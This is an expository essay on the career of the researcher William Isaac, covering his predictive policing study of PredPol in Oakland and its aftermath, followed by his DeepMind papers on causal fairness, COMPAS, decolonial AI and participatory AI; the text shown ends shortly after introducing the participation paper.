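# The career and work of William Isaac, from policing data to Google DeepMind

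## Training, posts and present role

William Isaac is a political scientist who studies the social effects of artificial intelligence at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory. As a doctoral student he worked on predictive policing, which uses statistical models trained on police records to forecast where crimes will happen or who will commit them. In 2016 he and the statistician Kristian Lum published a simulation of one such program in Oakland, California. He later joined DeepMind, where he has co-written papers on fairness, the legacy of colonial rule in AI, and how to test generative AI for harm.

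Isaac's career is of interest mainly because of the route he took. *Meet the philosopher inside Google DeepMind*, a Next Web article about the political philosopher Iason Gabriel, describes two camps in thinking about AI risk when Gabriel joined the company in 2017. One, called "AI safety", worried mostly about what very capable future systems might do. The other, usually called AI ethics, dealt with harm that automated decisions were already doing to people. Isaac came from the study of present harm, and much of his later work is on safety evaluation, meaning structured tests of whether an AI system causes, or could cause, a given harm.

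### From political science to police data

Isaac took a master's degree in public policy at George Mason University and a doctorate in political science at Michigan State. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG) lists both degrees without years. He was still a doctoral candidate in July 2017, when Michigan Public aired *Using big data to predict crime might be a flawed approach* (2017), a radio interview about predictive policing. He held the doctorate by November 2020, according to the biography printed with *Can an algorithmic society be ethical?* (2020), his recorded conversation with the philosopher and chess grandmaster Jonathan Rowson.

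The policing research therefore dates from graduate school. Isaac did it with HRDAG, a San Francisco non-profit that applies statistics to evidence of human rights abuses. Truth commissions (official inquiries into past abuses), international criminal tribunals and campaigning organisations have used HRDAG's work, and it has had partners on five continents. Science News' *Data-driven crime prediction fails to erase human bias* names Lum as the leader of its project on policing in the United States and Isaac as a colleague. HRDAG calls Isaac's former post "research consultant", while some later biographies have "research advisor"; either title suggests an outside collaborator more than a member of staff. Lum announced the Oakland study in HRDAG's *Predictive Policing Reinforces Police Bias* in October 2016, on the day it came out in *Significance*, a statistics magazine. Isaac later described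 his career in the same magazine.

*Why big-data analysis of police activity is inherently biased* (2017), a short article for general readers that Isaac wrote with Andi Dixon, gives the clearest view of what he thought should happen to police software at this stage. It responded to a plan by Chicago's mayor, Rahm Emanuel, to expand the police department's use of predictive software. The software would pick out neighbourhoods for extra patrols and name individuals likely to commit or suffer violence, some of whom might get a warning visit from an officer. Isaac and Dixon objected that the figures behind such forecasts do not measure crime. An emergency call may not involve a crime at all, and an arrest partly reflects which offences the police had decided to look for.

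Despite the article's title, Isaac and Dixon thought police departments could still use data analysis, but they wanted residents and police to discuss priorities first so that the software could reflect them. They also wanted independent experts or human rights groups to audit the algorithms and data regularly. A vendor that kept its algorithm secret would still have to give outsiders a way to test it. Departments that scored individuals, as Chicago did, would owe those people an explanation a human could understand, and nobody would be allowed to discriminate against a person because of a prediction. Under these proposals, anyone who claims a system is unbiased has to prove it from how the system performs. Isaac's later papers on generative AI start from a similar concern with performance in use, though the systems and harms are very different.

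*Hope, Hype, and Fear* (2017), which Isaac wrote alone for the *Ohio State Journal of Criminal Law*, looked beyond policing to "algorithmic decision systems", meaning statistical or computational techniques designed to assist human decisions. Isaac attributed their spread to cheaper computing and plentiful digital storage. Public agencies also adopted them because they had to stretch limited budgets while the public demanded more equity and accountability. Advocates assumed that objective data would let government overcome historical inequalities. The policing research challenged that assumption, because records made by an unequal institution may perpetuate its inequality.

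The Open Society Foundations, the grant-making network founded by the financier George Soros, then funded a year of Isaac's work on the subject through a fellowship. He was one of 13 fellows from 11 countries, and the foundations list the fellowship under 2018. *Open Society Fellows to Address Global Human Rights Crisis* gives his project as the human rights implications of using predictive algorithms in policing, and the stipend as $80,000 to $100,000 plus project support. The fellowship shifted his work on policing from statistics to human rights. The cohort was the programme's first with a single theme, a perceived worldwide retreat from human rights. The other fellows included Rowson, as well as a journalist studying Boko Haram's recruitment and an artist working on societies run by algorithm. Fellows worked independently and met to try out ideas on one another.

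### DeepMind and the sequence of titles

Isaac then joined DeepMind, a company that built the kind of technology he had been criticising from outside. Google had bought it in 2014 for $650 million, according to *'There's this deep mystery of what, actually, is this thing?'*, a *Guardian* profile of Gabriel reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. In October 2017, DeepMind announced its Ethics & Society unit to help technologists put ethics into practice and to help society anticipate and direct the effects of AI. Isaac's biographies from his first years there list him on this team, with "fairness and governance of AI systems" as his field.

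Isaac joined DeepMind after the fellowship and before October 2020. In *AI for everyone*, an episode of DeepMind's podcast, the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him and Verity Harding, who co-led Ethics & Society. The episode notes recommend a museum exhibition open until October 2020, so the interview was recorded before then. Isaac's title in the episode is research scientist.

By November 2020, when the conversation with Rowson appeared, he was a senior research scientist. He still had that title in March 2021, when HRDAG announced his appointment to its advisory board. He then became a staff research scientist, which at Google is one grade above senior. Biographies of him from the Simons Foundation, a New York funder of science, and the Social Science Research Council use this title. Both are undated but mention his seat on HRDAG's board, so they were written in 2021 or later.

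Isaac now describes himself as a principal scientist at Google DeepMind, according to an aggregator's June 2026 copy of his X profile. This is more recent than anything on the institutional pages, several of which are out of date. HRDAG's short biography gives 2025 as the end of his board term but still lists him as a senior research scientist. The Social Science Research Council's page has "senior" in the heading and "staff" in the text below it. A reader who looks Isaac up on one of these sites could easily find a title that is five years old.

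### Outside roles

Isaac's longest outside connection is with HRDAG, an organisation that scrutinises police technology. He sat on its advisory board from 2021 to 2025, keeping a formal tie to it for several years after he went to work for a technology company. The board also included the chair, Julie Broome, and two other members, Dinah PoKempner and Margot Gerritsen. When he joined, Isaac said he had learned a great deal from Megan Price, the executive director, and her colleague Patrick Ball, and that he hoped to advise on newer work in areas such as criminal justice. Price expected his knowledge of fairness and AI to help as the group did more work on those subjects.

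Isaac also served on the steering committee that informed the creation of the Just Tech Fellowship, a Social Science Research Council programme for people who study technology and social justice. He then served on the fellowship's advisory board from 2021 to 2023.

The third connection is with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation that began at Oxford University and is now an independent non-profit. GovAI lists Isaac as an affiliate, but it is hard to tell how active he has been there. It links no publications to his name, and its biography of him is one of those with the old "senior" title, so the affiliation may also be out of date.

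### Algorithmic fairness and the word "sociotechnical"

Algorithmic fairness, a term that recurs in Isaac's biographies and papers, is the study of when automated decisions treat people or groups unjustly, and of how to measure and correct this. Hiring is one example. DeepMind's further resources for the podcast episode include *Survival of the Best Fit*, an online game that demonstrates some of the ways bias can get into a hiring system.

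Suppose a firm with 100 places has 100 male and 100 female applicants, and a program trained on managers' past ratings of staff rates 60 of the men and 40 of the women as suitable. One idea of fairness is that both groups should have the same success rate. The firm would then take 50 men and 50 women, turning away 10 men the program rated suitable and accepting 10 women it did not. Another idea is that everyone should face the same standard, in which case the firm would take 60 men and 40 women. Both ideas have merit, but the firm cannot satisfy both unless the program's ratings change.

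Neither rule corrects for bias in the managers' own judgments. If managers underrated women for years, the figure of 40 is wrong, and a program that copies the managers perfectly will copy the mistake. Deleting the applicant's sex from the data may not help, because other details, such as a career break or the name of a college, can give the program much the same information. Isaac and Dixon doubted for a similar reason that leaving out race or gender would make a model neutral in practice. HRDAG's *How Predictive Policing Reinforces Bias* (2019) explains that the bias comes from the people who made the data, in this case police officers, through their past decisions about whom to arrest and where.

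If the managers' ratings may be the problem, a better formula is not enough, and someone has to study the managers. "Sociotechnical" roughly describes this approach, which studies a technology together with the people, institutions and conditions in which it is used. Isaac and Dixon's article gives a good everyday example, though they use it to make a point about flawed data. In 2008 Google launched Flu Trends, which looked for places where many people were searching for flu symptoms, so that it could warn health authorities of an outbreak. In early 2012 Google changed its search engine to suggest a diagnosis when somebody typed a word such as "cough" or "fever", and searches for flu-related terms went up. Flu Trends then predicted an outbreak twice as big as federal health officials expected, and far bigger than the one that came. Someone who checked only the model's arithmetic could have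 missed the problem, because the search engine had changed, and so had what people searched for.

How a forecast is used matters as much as its inputs. Isaac and Dixon mention that Toronto and other Canadian cities were using predictive models to connect residents with social services instead of increasing police patrols. A forecast that a household is at risk of violence could in principle lead to either response, and the people living there would experience the two very differently.

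Isaac made the general case in a Simons Foundation public lecture, *Algorithmic Fairness from a Sociotechnical Lens*. According to the abstract, many AI systems already in use had shown serious risks, with the potential for acute harm to historically marginalised people. Others had responded with ethical guidelines and technical fixes, but Isaac argued that neither would be effective unless it took meaningful account of social and historical insight. He proposed evaluations that combine data science with the social sciences, and planned to discuss why this is hard in practice.

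Calling a technology sociotechnical can add little, since people use every technology. The word seems most useful when it prompts a tester to check something they would otherwise have skipped, as it would have with Flu Trends, where the tester needed to watch for a change in a different Google product. Such a search also takes more effort than checking the model alone, because it needs people who know the institution as well as people who know the software, and it has no obvious stopping point.

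## The Oakland study of predictive policing

*To predict and serve?* (2016), Lum and Isaac's article in *Significance*, begins with a Chicago police commander's unannounced visit in late 2013 to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old Black man with no violent criminal record. The commander warned him not to commit any more crimes. McDaniel was one of about 400 people on the department's "heat list" of those it expected to be involved in violence. For their experiment, Lum and Isaac used PredPol, a program that forecasts places instead of people, from one of the largest vendors of predictive policing software in the United States. They tested where it would have sent police in Oakland to look for drug crime.

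### What police records measure

Lum and Isaac had already argued in the Oakland study that police figures do not measure crime, a point Isaac later repeated in his article with Dixon. They thought the figures reflected a mixture of crime, policing strategy and relations between police and residents, since officers find more crime where they patrol and people who distrust the police may report less. They did not know how much of the distortion came from police and how much from residents, and they expected this to vary by type of crime.

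Isaac gathered evidence of both effects in his doctoral dissertation, *Human in the Loop* (2018). New York police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003, after the department adopted a strategy of pursuing minor offences. Public marijuana use is very unlikely to have risen twentyfold. In Milwaukee, residents of minority neighbourhoods made about 22,200 fewer emergency calls than expected after police officers beat Frank Jude.

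Lum and Isaac therefore wrote that software trained on such records is "predicting future policing, not future crime".

### An independent estimate of drug use

To find out how far the records depart from actual crime, Lum and Isaac needed data that did not come from the police. For most offences, no such data exist at the neighbourhood level. Drug use is a partial exception, because a representative sample of Americans answers questions about it in the National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Lum and Isaac applied the 2011 survey to a synthetic population of Oakland, a computer-generated set of residents matching the city's demographics, to estimate the number of drug users in each square of a grid laid over the city.

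Drug arrests in 2010 clustered around West Oakland and International Boulevard, where residents were largely non-white and on low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters. The estimated rate of drug use, however, was fairly even across the city, so the estimated number of users varied mainly with the number of residents.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues reused the Oakland data in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). The region with the most police records had 609 past incidents, while one they picked at random from those with far fewer had 7. Yet the estimated number of drug incidents was 3.69 a day in the first region and 2.36 a day in the second.

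Lum and Isaac accepted that a national survey may not fit Oakland perfectly and that some people conceal their drug use, but replied that people have much more reason to hide drugs from the police than from health researchers. That seems right, but the estimate has other problems. According to HRDAG's summary, the study assumes that drug users commit drug crimes where they live, which is wrong for anyone who buys or sells across town. The method also assigns drug use according to the kinds of people who live in each square, so it could easily miss a local drug market. The true pattern was probably less even than the estimate, though the error would have to be very large to explain a 200-fold difference in arrests.

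### How PredPol makes a forecast

Lum and Isaac could run PredPol's algorithm because researchers associated with the company had published it. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*, adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks. They divided each police district into boxes 150 metres square. Each box has a constant background rate of crime, and every recent recorded crime in the box adds a boost that fades with time, since one crime often follows another in the same place. In symbols:

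λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here λₙ(t) is the expected rate of crime in box n at time t, and μₙ is the background rate. The sum covers every earlier recorded crime in the box, and tᵢ is the time of crime i. Each crime sets off an average of θ further crimes, and ω determines how quickly this effect fades. If ω were 0.1 per day, the effect would halve about every seven days. In the trials, the software estimated all these quantities from the previous 365 days of records. It then ranked the boxes and put the top 20 on a map for patrol officers.

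Race does not appear in the formula, and PredPol's founders called the system race-neutral because it used only the type, place and time of past crimes. But the formula's only data about a box are the crimes recorded there. If police recorded no drug crime in a box all year, the forecast for that box will be about zero, however many drug users live there.

Lum and Isaac gave the algorithm Oakland's drug crime records, which according to Isaac's dissertation covered 2009 to 2011, and had it produce a forecast for every day of 2011. They then counted how often it picked each square on the map for extra patrols. It mostly picked areas already over-represented in the police records. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at roughly twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about equal across the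 groups. Low-income households would also have been targeted disproportionately.

Oakland police were already sending officers into these areas. Isaac said in a news interview reproduced in the AI Incident Database that departments basically used such software as "a tool to validate police decisions". The article adds that residents can expect a police chief to justify sending officers to the same neighbourhoods year after year, but a computer's map may pass as scientific even when it recommends the same thing.

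### The feedback loop

Lum and Isaac made these forecasts on the assumption that extra patrols do not change how many crimes police discover. They dropped that assumption in a second simulation. For each day of 2011, they increased the number of crimes observed in every targeted location by 20% and fed the additional crimes into later forecasts. The ratio of the predicted crime rate in targeted places to the rate elsewhere rose well above its level in the original run, as the algorithm placed more and more of the city's drug crime in the squares it had already targeted. Because the 20% was an assumption, the simulation shows the direction of the effect but little about its size in a real city.

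In an invented example, districts A and B have the same amount of drug use, but police used to patrol A more and have recorded 60 drug crimes there and 40 in B. In each round, the program sends an extra patrol to the district with more recorded drug crimes. The patrol therefore goes to A and finds 20 drug crimes, though it would have found 20 in B as well.

| | Records in A | Records in B | A's share |
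|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| After round 1 | 80 | 40 | 67% |
| After round 2 | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| After round 3 | 120 | 40 | 75% |

A now appears to have three times as much drug crime as B, up from one and a half times at the start. Every new record describes a real crime, but the error grows because the extra patrol never goes to B.

Dividing the patrols in proportion to the records would not help. Ensign and colleagues analysed this rule with an urn of coloured balls, a standard device in probability theory. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in A and black balls for crimes recorded in B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching district and put the ball back, adding another of the same colour if they find a crime. When the districts have equal crime, the long-run share of red balls is random, and its likely values depend on the balls in the urn at the start.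 In the illustration, A would on average keep its 60%, and the police would never learn that the districts are alike. When the crime rates differ even slightly, say 10% and 11%, every patrol eventually goes to the district with the higher rate.

Ensign and colleagues then tried the model on the two Oakland regions with the most records. The estimates of drug use implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to the first region, but the model converged on sending all of them there. Residents can report crimes where no officer is patrolling, so including their reports reduced the error, but did not remove it.

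Ensign and colleagues proposed discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police would drop 90% of the crimes that officers discover there, and only 10% of those they discover in B. This changes only the data that goes into PredPol. In simulations of PredPol over a year, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right split. Ensign and colleagues warned, however, that the remedy might fail unless officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. Even if it stopped the feedback loop, officers could still be biased in which crimes they chose to record.

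### The dispute over drug crime

The law professor Andrew Guthrie Ferguson set out the main objection in an article for The Appeal, *The Truth About Predictive Policing and Race*. He wrote that PredPol avoided forecasting drug crime or using arrests because the company knew the results would be discriminatory. Oakland also did not use PredPol. Ferguson agreed that a program trained on drug arrests would reproduce the pattern of arrests, but thought a *New York Times* opinion piece had made a hypothetical study sound like a description of Oakland. He considered Chicago's heat list, which did use arrests, a more urgent target.

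Isaac and Lum answered in January 2018 with *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race*. They had chosen drug crime because the health survey gave them data to compare with police records, and such data are harder to find for property or violent crime. They argued that the underlying problem affects all kinds of police records.

They also disputed that the scenario was remote. Police in Kent, England, had used PredPol for nuisance crimes, where officers have wide discretion. A team led by PredPol's co-founder George Mohler had won prizes in a federal forecasting contest that counted drug offences as "street crime". The town of Hamden, Connecticut, had invited PredPol and other vendors to bid for a contract to predict gang activity and drug crime. Oakland had approved $158,400 over two years for PredPol before the police cancelled the plan. Isaac's dissertation adds that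 a PredPol lobbyist, in emails to San Francisco police in 2012 and 2013, listed drug crime among the offences the company predicted.

The reply answers the claim that nobody would use PredPol this way well, but it is less convincing as evidence about burglary, which police mostly learn about from victims. Such a simulation can show where a given formula, applied to given records, would send patrols, but not whether officers would follow the forecasts or how many people they would arrest. The study's figures also apply only to drug crime, even if other police records have similar faults.

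*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, two of whom were among PredPol's founders, used data from an actual deployment, an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police. Each day, officers received a patrol map forecasting burglary, car theft and theft from cars. The map was made by either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random, and the officers did not know which. The proportions of Black, Latino and white people among those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Police made about twice as many arrests in the areas marked by the algorithm as in those marked by analysts, but the algorithm's areas also had more reported crime.

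The experiment provides better evidence about arrests than a simulation can, but it compares the algorithm with analysts who may have shared its bias. If both sent officers to the same over-policed neighbourhoods, the experiment would find no difference between them. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledged that they could not tell whether the arrests themselves were biased. They also said pessimism might be warranted about forecasts based on arrests or on crimes that officers have discretion to pursue, so the two sides were closer on drug crime than their argument suggests.

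Isaac and Lum disagreed more with Brantingham and colleagues about whether PredPol reduced crime. Mohler and colleagues had reported that crime in Los Angeles fell by an average of 7.4% with the algorithm's maps and 3.5% with the analysts' maps. Brantingham and colleagues conceded that these estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. Isaac and Lum cited a report by the news site Motherboard that crime fell by as much as 16% over the same period in Los Angeles divisions without PredPol.

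### Forecasts from 38 police agencies

Five years after the Oakland study, The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) reported the first independent analysis of PredPol's real forecasts across the country. Journalists from Gizmodo had found the forecasts on an unsecured server and analysed them with The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology. They downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions and kept 5.9 million, from 38 American police agencies with at least six months of data between 2018 and 2021. Lum and Isaac reviewed a draft of the methodology.

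The Markup counted the predictions in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the most-targeted 5% with the jurisdiction as a whole. The most-targeted areas had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents in 32 of the 38 jurisdictions and a higher proportion of low-income households in 27. The least-targeted areas had a higher proportion of white residents than the jurisdiction as a whole in 28. One block group in Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 predictions in nearly two years.

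The data also settled part of the dispute with Ferguson. In Piscataway, New Jersey, PredPol had made nearly 9,600 predictions for drug-related offences. Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, said PredPol told police agencies not to include such offences, but that the agencies made their own decisions.

MacDonald called the data "erroneous" and "incomplete". He said that Jacksonville had set up too many shifts, which produced extra predictions, and that the files for at least 20 departments included test reports from after they had stopped using the software. The Markup had already removed predictions from outside the dates of use it had confirmed. It kept Jacksonville's predictions because the police there had received them. On the racial disparity, MacDonald said some areas got more predictions because their residents reported more crime.

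That last argument is harder to dismiss, because The Markup had no independent measure of crime like the drug survey used in Oakland. It could show unequal targeting, but not how much of it was unwarranted. Reports from the public can also be biased. Isaac's dissertation cites British research in which non-white (except Asian) and low-income residents were less likely to report crimes, which would leave crime in their neighbourhoods undercounted. Victims' reports may therefore overstate or understate crime in such neighbourhoods. *Predictive Policing Is Still Racist*, a summary on the Just Tech site, says that training the tools on victims' reports instead of arrests does not appear to make them less biased.

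It is also unclear how much the forecasts affected anyone. The Markup found no strong correlation between predictions and arrests in the departments that supplied arrest data. Records from Plainfield, New Jersey, which may be incomplete, show officers responding to fewer than 2% of predictions. If officers ignore the forecasts, the feedback loop cannot start. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) explains that accuracy is also difficult to judge, because when an officer visits a box and no crime occurs, the forecast may have been wrong or the visit may have prevented the crime.

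### Oakland's ban

Opposition to PredPol in Oakland began before Lum and Isaac's study. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, asked the city council in June 2015 to remove the software from the budget, according to the group's *PredPol Software Purchase Canceled* (2017). Isaac and Lum later wrote that an internal police committee had found no credible evidence that PredPol reduced crime, and had worried about its effect on minority neighbourhoods. They said that studies such as theirs substantiated this worry, which is a weaker claim than saying the studies changed the committee's mind.

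*Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in the spring of 2020. Santa Cruz became the first American city to ban predictive policing that June, and Oakland's council then voted unanimously to ban both predictive policing and biometric surveillance. The Oakland ban took effect on 12 January 2021 (Burbank, 2021, *Oakland becomes first in the nation to ban predictive policing, biometric surveillance*).

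Oakland City Council's *Ordinance Amending Oakland Municipal Code Chapter 9.64* (2021) covers algorithms that forecast where or when crime is likely and algorithms that pick out individuals or groups. Police may still map past crimes. The preamble refers to "several studies" showing that these tools perpetuate systemic racism, but does not name them.

In a December 2020 letter to the council, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and 16 other organisations described the feedback loop and said it was part of the reason the city's privacy commission had recommended a ban. The letter does not cite Lum and Isaac, and neither it nor the ordinance shows that their study caused the ban.

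### Later work by Isaac and Lum

In December 2016, Isaac and Lum made their case to a wider readership in a USA Today column, *Predictive policing violates more than it protects*. It compared police forecasting to the way technology companies and political campaigns target customers and voters. Isaac's dissertation then shifted focus from the algorithm to the people using it. Its first chapter has the same title as his law journal article, "Hope, Hype, and Fear".

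The second chapter concerns Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistic tends to become unreliable once officials use it for control. Isaac applied this idea to study whether the arrival of PredPol changed how Los Angeles police reported property crime. He took his method from election monitoring, where political scientists look for suspicious patterns in the digits of vote counts. He treated the feedback loop as a related problem, in which recorded crime becomes an increasingly poor measure of actual crime. For this he drew on a 2016 paper about problems in AI safety by Dario Amodei and colleagues, which shows that he was connecting police data with that field before he joined DeepMind.

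Lum was HRDAG's lead statistician when the Oakland study came out. She later worked at the University of Pennsylvania and had moved to Twitter by the time The Markup published its analysis in 2021. She has since reportedly joined Google DeepMind.

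## Fairness, colonial history and public participation

At DeepMind, Isaac returned to the problem of biased records with Silvia Chiappa, a research scientist there. Chiappa and Isaac (2019) argued in *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* that choosing the right fairness test for a model requires first asking how unfairness got into its training data. In later papers with other colleagues, Isaac looked for the origins of unfairness in colonial history, and then asked who should help decide how AI systems behave.

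### Fair and unfair causes

A causal Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, each running from a cause to something it directly affects. A trait such as sex can influence a decision along any path of arrows from the trait to the decision. Chiappa and Isaac considered a dataset unfair if the trait affects the decision, or the information behind it, along an unfair path.

Chiappa and Isaac's main example is a college where admission depends on an applicant's qualifications, choice of department and gender, and where women apply more often to certain departments. Gender can affect admission directly, if the college treats a man and a woman differently when they have the same qualifications and chose the same department. They considered this certainly unfair. Gender can also affect admission through the choice of department, if women tend to apply to departments that reject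 more people.

Whether it is fair for gender to affect admission through the choice of department depends on who is responsible for applicants' choices and for departments' admission rates. The college might reply that applicants choose their own departments, but a critic might answer that society had discouraged women from applying to the others. If the college lowered admission rates in the departments women prefer, it would be acting unfairly itself.

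The diagram makes it possible to measure each route separately. In the simplest version, in which effects add up, the equations are:

D = d₀ + aG + noise

S = s₀ + bG + cQ + eD + noise

G is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, Q is qualifications, D describes the department and S is the applicant's admission score. The direct effect of gender is b. The effect through the department is a × e, because effects multiply along a route.

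In an example with invented numbers, the college admits anyone who scores at least 65 and takes 4 points off women's scores directly. D measures how competitive a department is. Women apply to departments that average 2 units more competitive, and each unit lowers an applicant's score by 3 points. Women therefore score 4 + (2 × 3) = 10 points lower on average than men with the same qualifications. If the effect of department choice is fair, only the 4 points taken off directly are unfair.

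The same reasoning applies to individuals. A woman who scored 58 would have scored 62 without the direct penalty, and the college would still have rejected her. If the department route is also unfair, correcting for it adds another 6 points and she gets in with 68. Her admission therefore depends on a moral judgement about the department route. Chiappa and Isaac wrote that such judgements need careful ethical and sociological thought, and that it may not be possible to make them from a dataset alone.

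Chiappa and Isaac did not consider every link between a trait and a decision suspect. They saw no problem, for example, with a correlation between religion and hiring that arises because education affects how religious people are and the employer looks only at education. Someone might still object if the job did not require that education.

Another of their examples shows that removing sex from the data can cause unfairness. Suppose a music school's entrance test gives women 5 points less than men of equal talent, but its final exam is fair. A model that predicts exam results from entrance scores alone will underrate the women. A model that is also given each student's sex can add the 5 points back. *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* (2022), which cites Chiappa and Isaac's paper and thanks Isaac for comments, looks for general conditions under which a model introduces unfairness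 in this way.

People must also decide which arrows to draw, and two experts could draw different diagrams that both fit the data. Chiappa and Isaac acknowledged that they had not covered how difficult it is to choose a diagram or estimate the strength of its arrows. This is a large omission, since anyone using the method has to do both before calculating anything. Still, a diagram lets critics see the assumptions, and researchers have continued to use such diagrams for this purpose. *A Systems Thinking Approach to Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) uses them to compare policies, such as ignoring a protected trait and considering it through affirmative action.

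### The argument about COMPAS

Chiappa and Isaac applied their approach to COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had examined its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the program rated 44.9% of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23.5% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it rated 47.7% of white defendants as low risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants.

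Equivant, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its scores meant the same thing for both races. Within each risk category, roughly the same proportion of Black and white defendants reoffended.

Both sides' figures were correct, and researchers showed that an imperfect tool generally cannot pass both tests when the groups reoffend at different rates. For example, a tool might flag 80% of future reoffenders and 20% of everyone else in each of two groups of 100 people. If 50 people in the first group reoffend, the tool flags 40 of them and 10 others, so 80% of its flags are correct. If 20 people in the second group reoffend, it flags 16 of them and 16 others, so only half of its flags are correct. In Broward County, the recorded reoffending rates were 52% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

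Chiappa and Isaac argued that neither test suited COMPAS, so the conflict between the two tests was irrelevant. Both tests compare the program's predictions with recorded reoffending, and those records depend partly on where police patrol. A program that predicted the records perfectly would make no errors for either race, so it would pass both tests while reproducing any bias in the policing. The Oakland study had made the same argument about predicting where crime will happen, and Chiappa and Isaac applied it to predicting who will reoffend.

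It is a good reason to distrust the two tests, but not to call the conflict between them irrelevant. Chiappa and Isaac offered only a "possible" diagram of the COMPAS data and did not estimate how much of the 13-point gap in recorded reoffending came from policing. To the extent that the gap is real, the conflict remains. A judge deciding whom to release also needs some way to assess the program, and Chiappa and Isaac did not work one out for this case.

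### What "Decolonial AI" argues

A diagram can show that police patrol some neighbourhoods more than others, but it can't show how this came about. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) looked to colonial history for such explanations. Isaac wrote the paper with Shakir Mohamed, a colleague at DeepMind, and Marie-Therese Png, who was at the University of Oxford, and all three contributed equally.

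Colonial powers seized territory, exploited its land and labour, and controlled its societies. "Coloniality" refers to the patterns of power that outlast colonial rule. Mohamed and colleagues drew on the sociologist Aníbal Quijano, who traced these patterns in authority, the economy, gender and sexuality, and knowledge. They also borrowed the terms "metropole", for a centre of power, and "periphery", for the people and places with less power. They suggested that technology corporations, one of which employed two of the three authors, could count as metropoles today, with consumers and civil society at the periphery.

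Mohamed and colleagues divided the resulting harms into three kinds. "Algorithmic oppression" means that automated systems help keep one social group below another. The paper's examples include the Oakland study and hate speech detectors that have labelled Black and queer people's ordinary ways of speaking as toxic.

"Algorithmic exploitation" means that the industry around AI takes unfair advantage of people, often those already marginalised. Many AI models learn from data labelled by low-paid workers, some of them prisoners. Mohamed and colleagues accepted that this work can bring flexible jobs and economic development, but noted that many of the workers live in former colonies, and thought colonial history helped explain the weak labour protection there.

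Mohamed and colleagues also classed it as exploitation when a company tests software abroad because the law at home is stricter. Their example is Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked on elections in Nigeria in 2015 and Kenya in 2017. They say it chose these countries partly for their weaker data protection laws and intended to use the tools later in American and British elections. The Kenyan case fits this account poorly, because the 2017 election came after the 2016 American presidential election and Britain's referendum that year on leaving the European Union.

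The third kind, "algorithmic dispossession", occurs when rules concentrate power, assets or rights in the hands of a minority. At the 2019 G20 summit, several developing countries, including India, Indonesia and South Africa, refused to sign the Osaka Track, a declaration on the movement of data between countries, because they did not think it represented their interests. Mohamed and colleagues feared that richer countries would write the rules for AI in the same way. A review they cited found that Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia were underrepresented in the debate on AI ethics.

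This concern also shaped their view of AI safety. The Asilomar principles, an early set of guidelines from 2017, focused on lethal autonomous weapons and the safety of future AI with very general abilities. Mohamed and colleagues called both issues critical, but pointed out that risks to peace and security affect conflict zones in developing countries first. Safety researchers try to make a system do what people want, which raises the question of whose wishes it should follow. Mohamed and colleagues therefore wanted discussion of "social safety" alongside technical safety. Their colleague Iason Gabriel also tried to bring the two camps together in a 2020 paper on values and alignment, according to The Next Web.

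Isaac and Rowson recorded their conversation about the risks and possibilities of "an algorithmic society" on 9 July 2020, about six weeks after a journal accepted "Decolonial AI". They spent the last few minutes on race, which the Black Lives Matter demonstrations had made a prominent subject.

### Three tactics and their limits

Mohamed and colleagues proposed three tactics for people who work on AI. The first is to question the assumptions and politics of a system while building it, instead of leaving this to a later ethics review. They took the idea from Philip Agre, who called it a "critical technical practice" in 1997. One example they cited was fairness measures that use causal reasoning to account for context, including Chiappa and Isaac's.

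In their second tactic, "reverse tutelage", people at the centre learn from those at the periphery. Their example was a program that scores how toxic a comment is. Users affected by the program exposed its limitations, and its developers documented improvements in later versions.

The third tactic is to build political communities in which developers act in solidarity with the people their systems affect, not as their benefactors. Mohamed and colleagues wanted support for grassroots groups such as Data for Black Lives and the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning organisation.

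Critics of decolonial thought had warned that dividing the world into metropole and periphery can reduce people's lives to "the West and the rest", and that scholars may end up speaking for the oppressed. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses and recommended that researchers combine the theory with economic analysis, literary criticism and other approaches.

Colonial history does not always change what anyone should do. Data labellers need better pay and conditions whether or not their country was once a colony. History makes more difference when a company wants to test a system on people whom earlier researchers abused, because those people have good reason to demand stronger safeguards. Mohamed and colleagues also wrote far more about how developers should think than about how outsiders could make a company change its plans.

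### What participation is for

Two years later, Mohamed and Isaac co-wrote a paper on the role of outsiders. Its lead author, Abeba Birhane, worked on it as an intern at DeepMind. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) supported participatory AI, which involves affected people in decisions about how a system is designed, built or used. These people know things that designers do not, and their involvement can make decisions more accountable. At its best, participation also gives them skills and power that they keep after the project ends.

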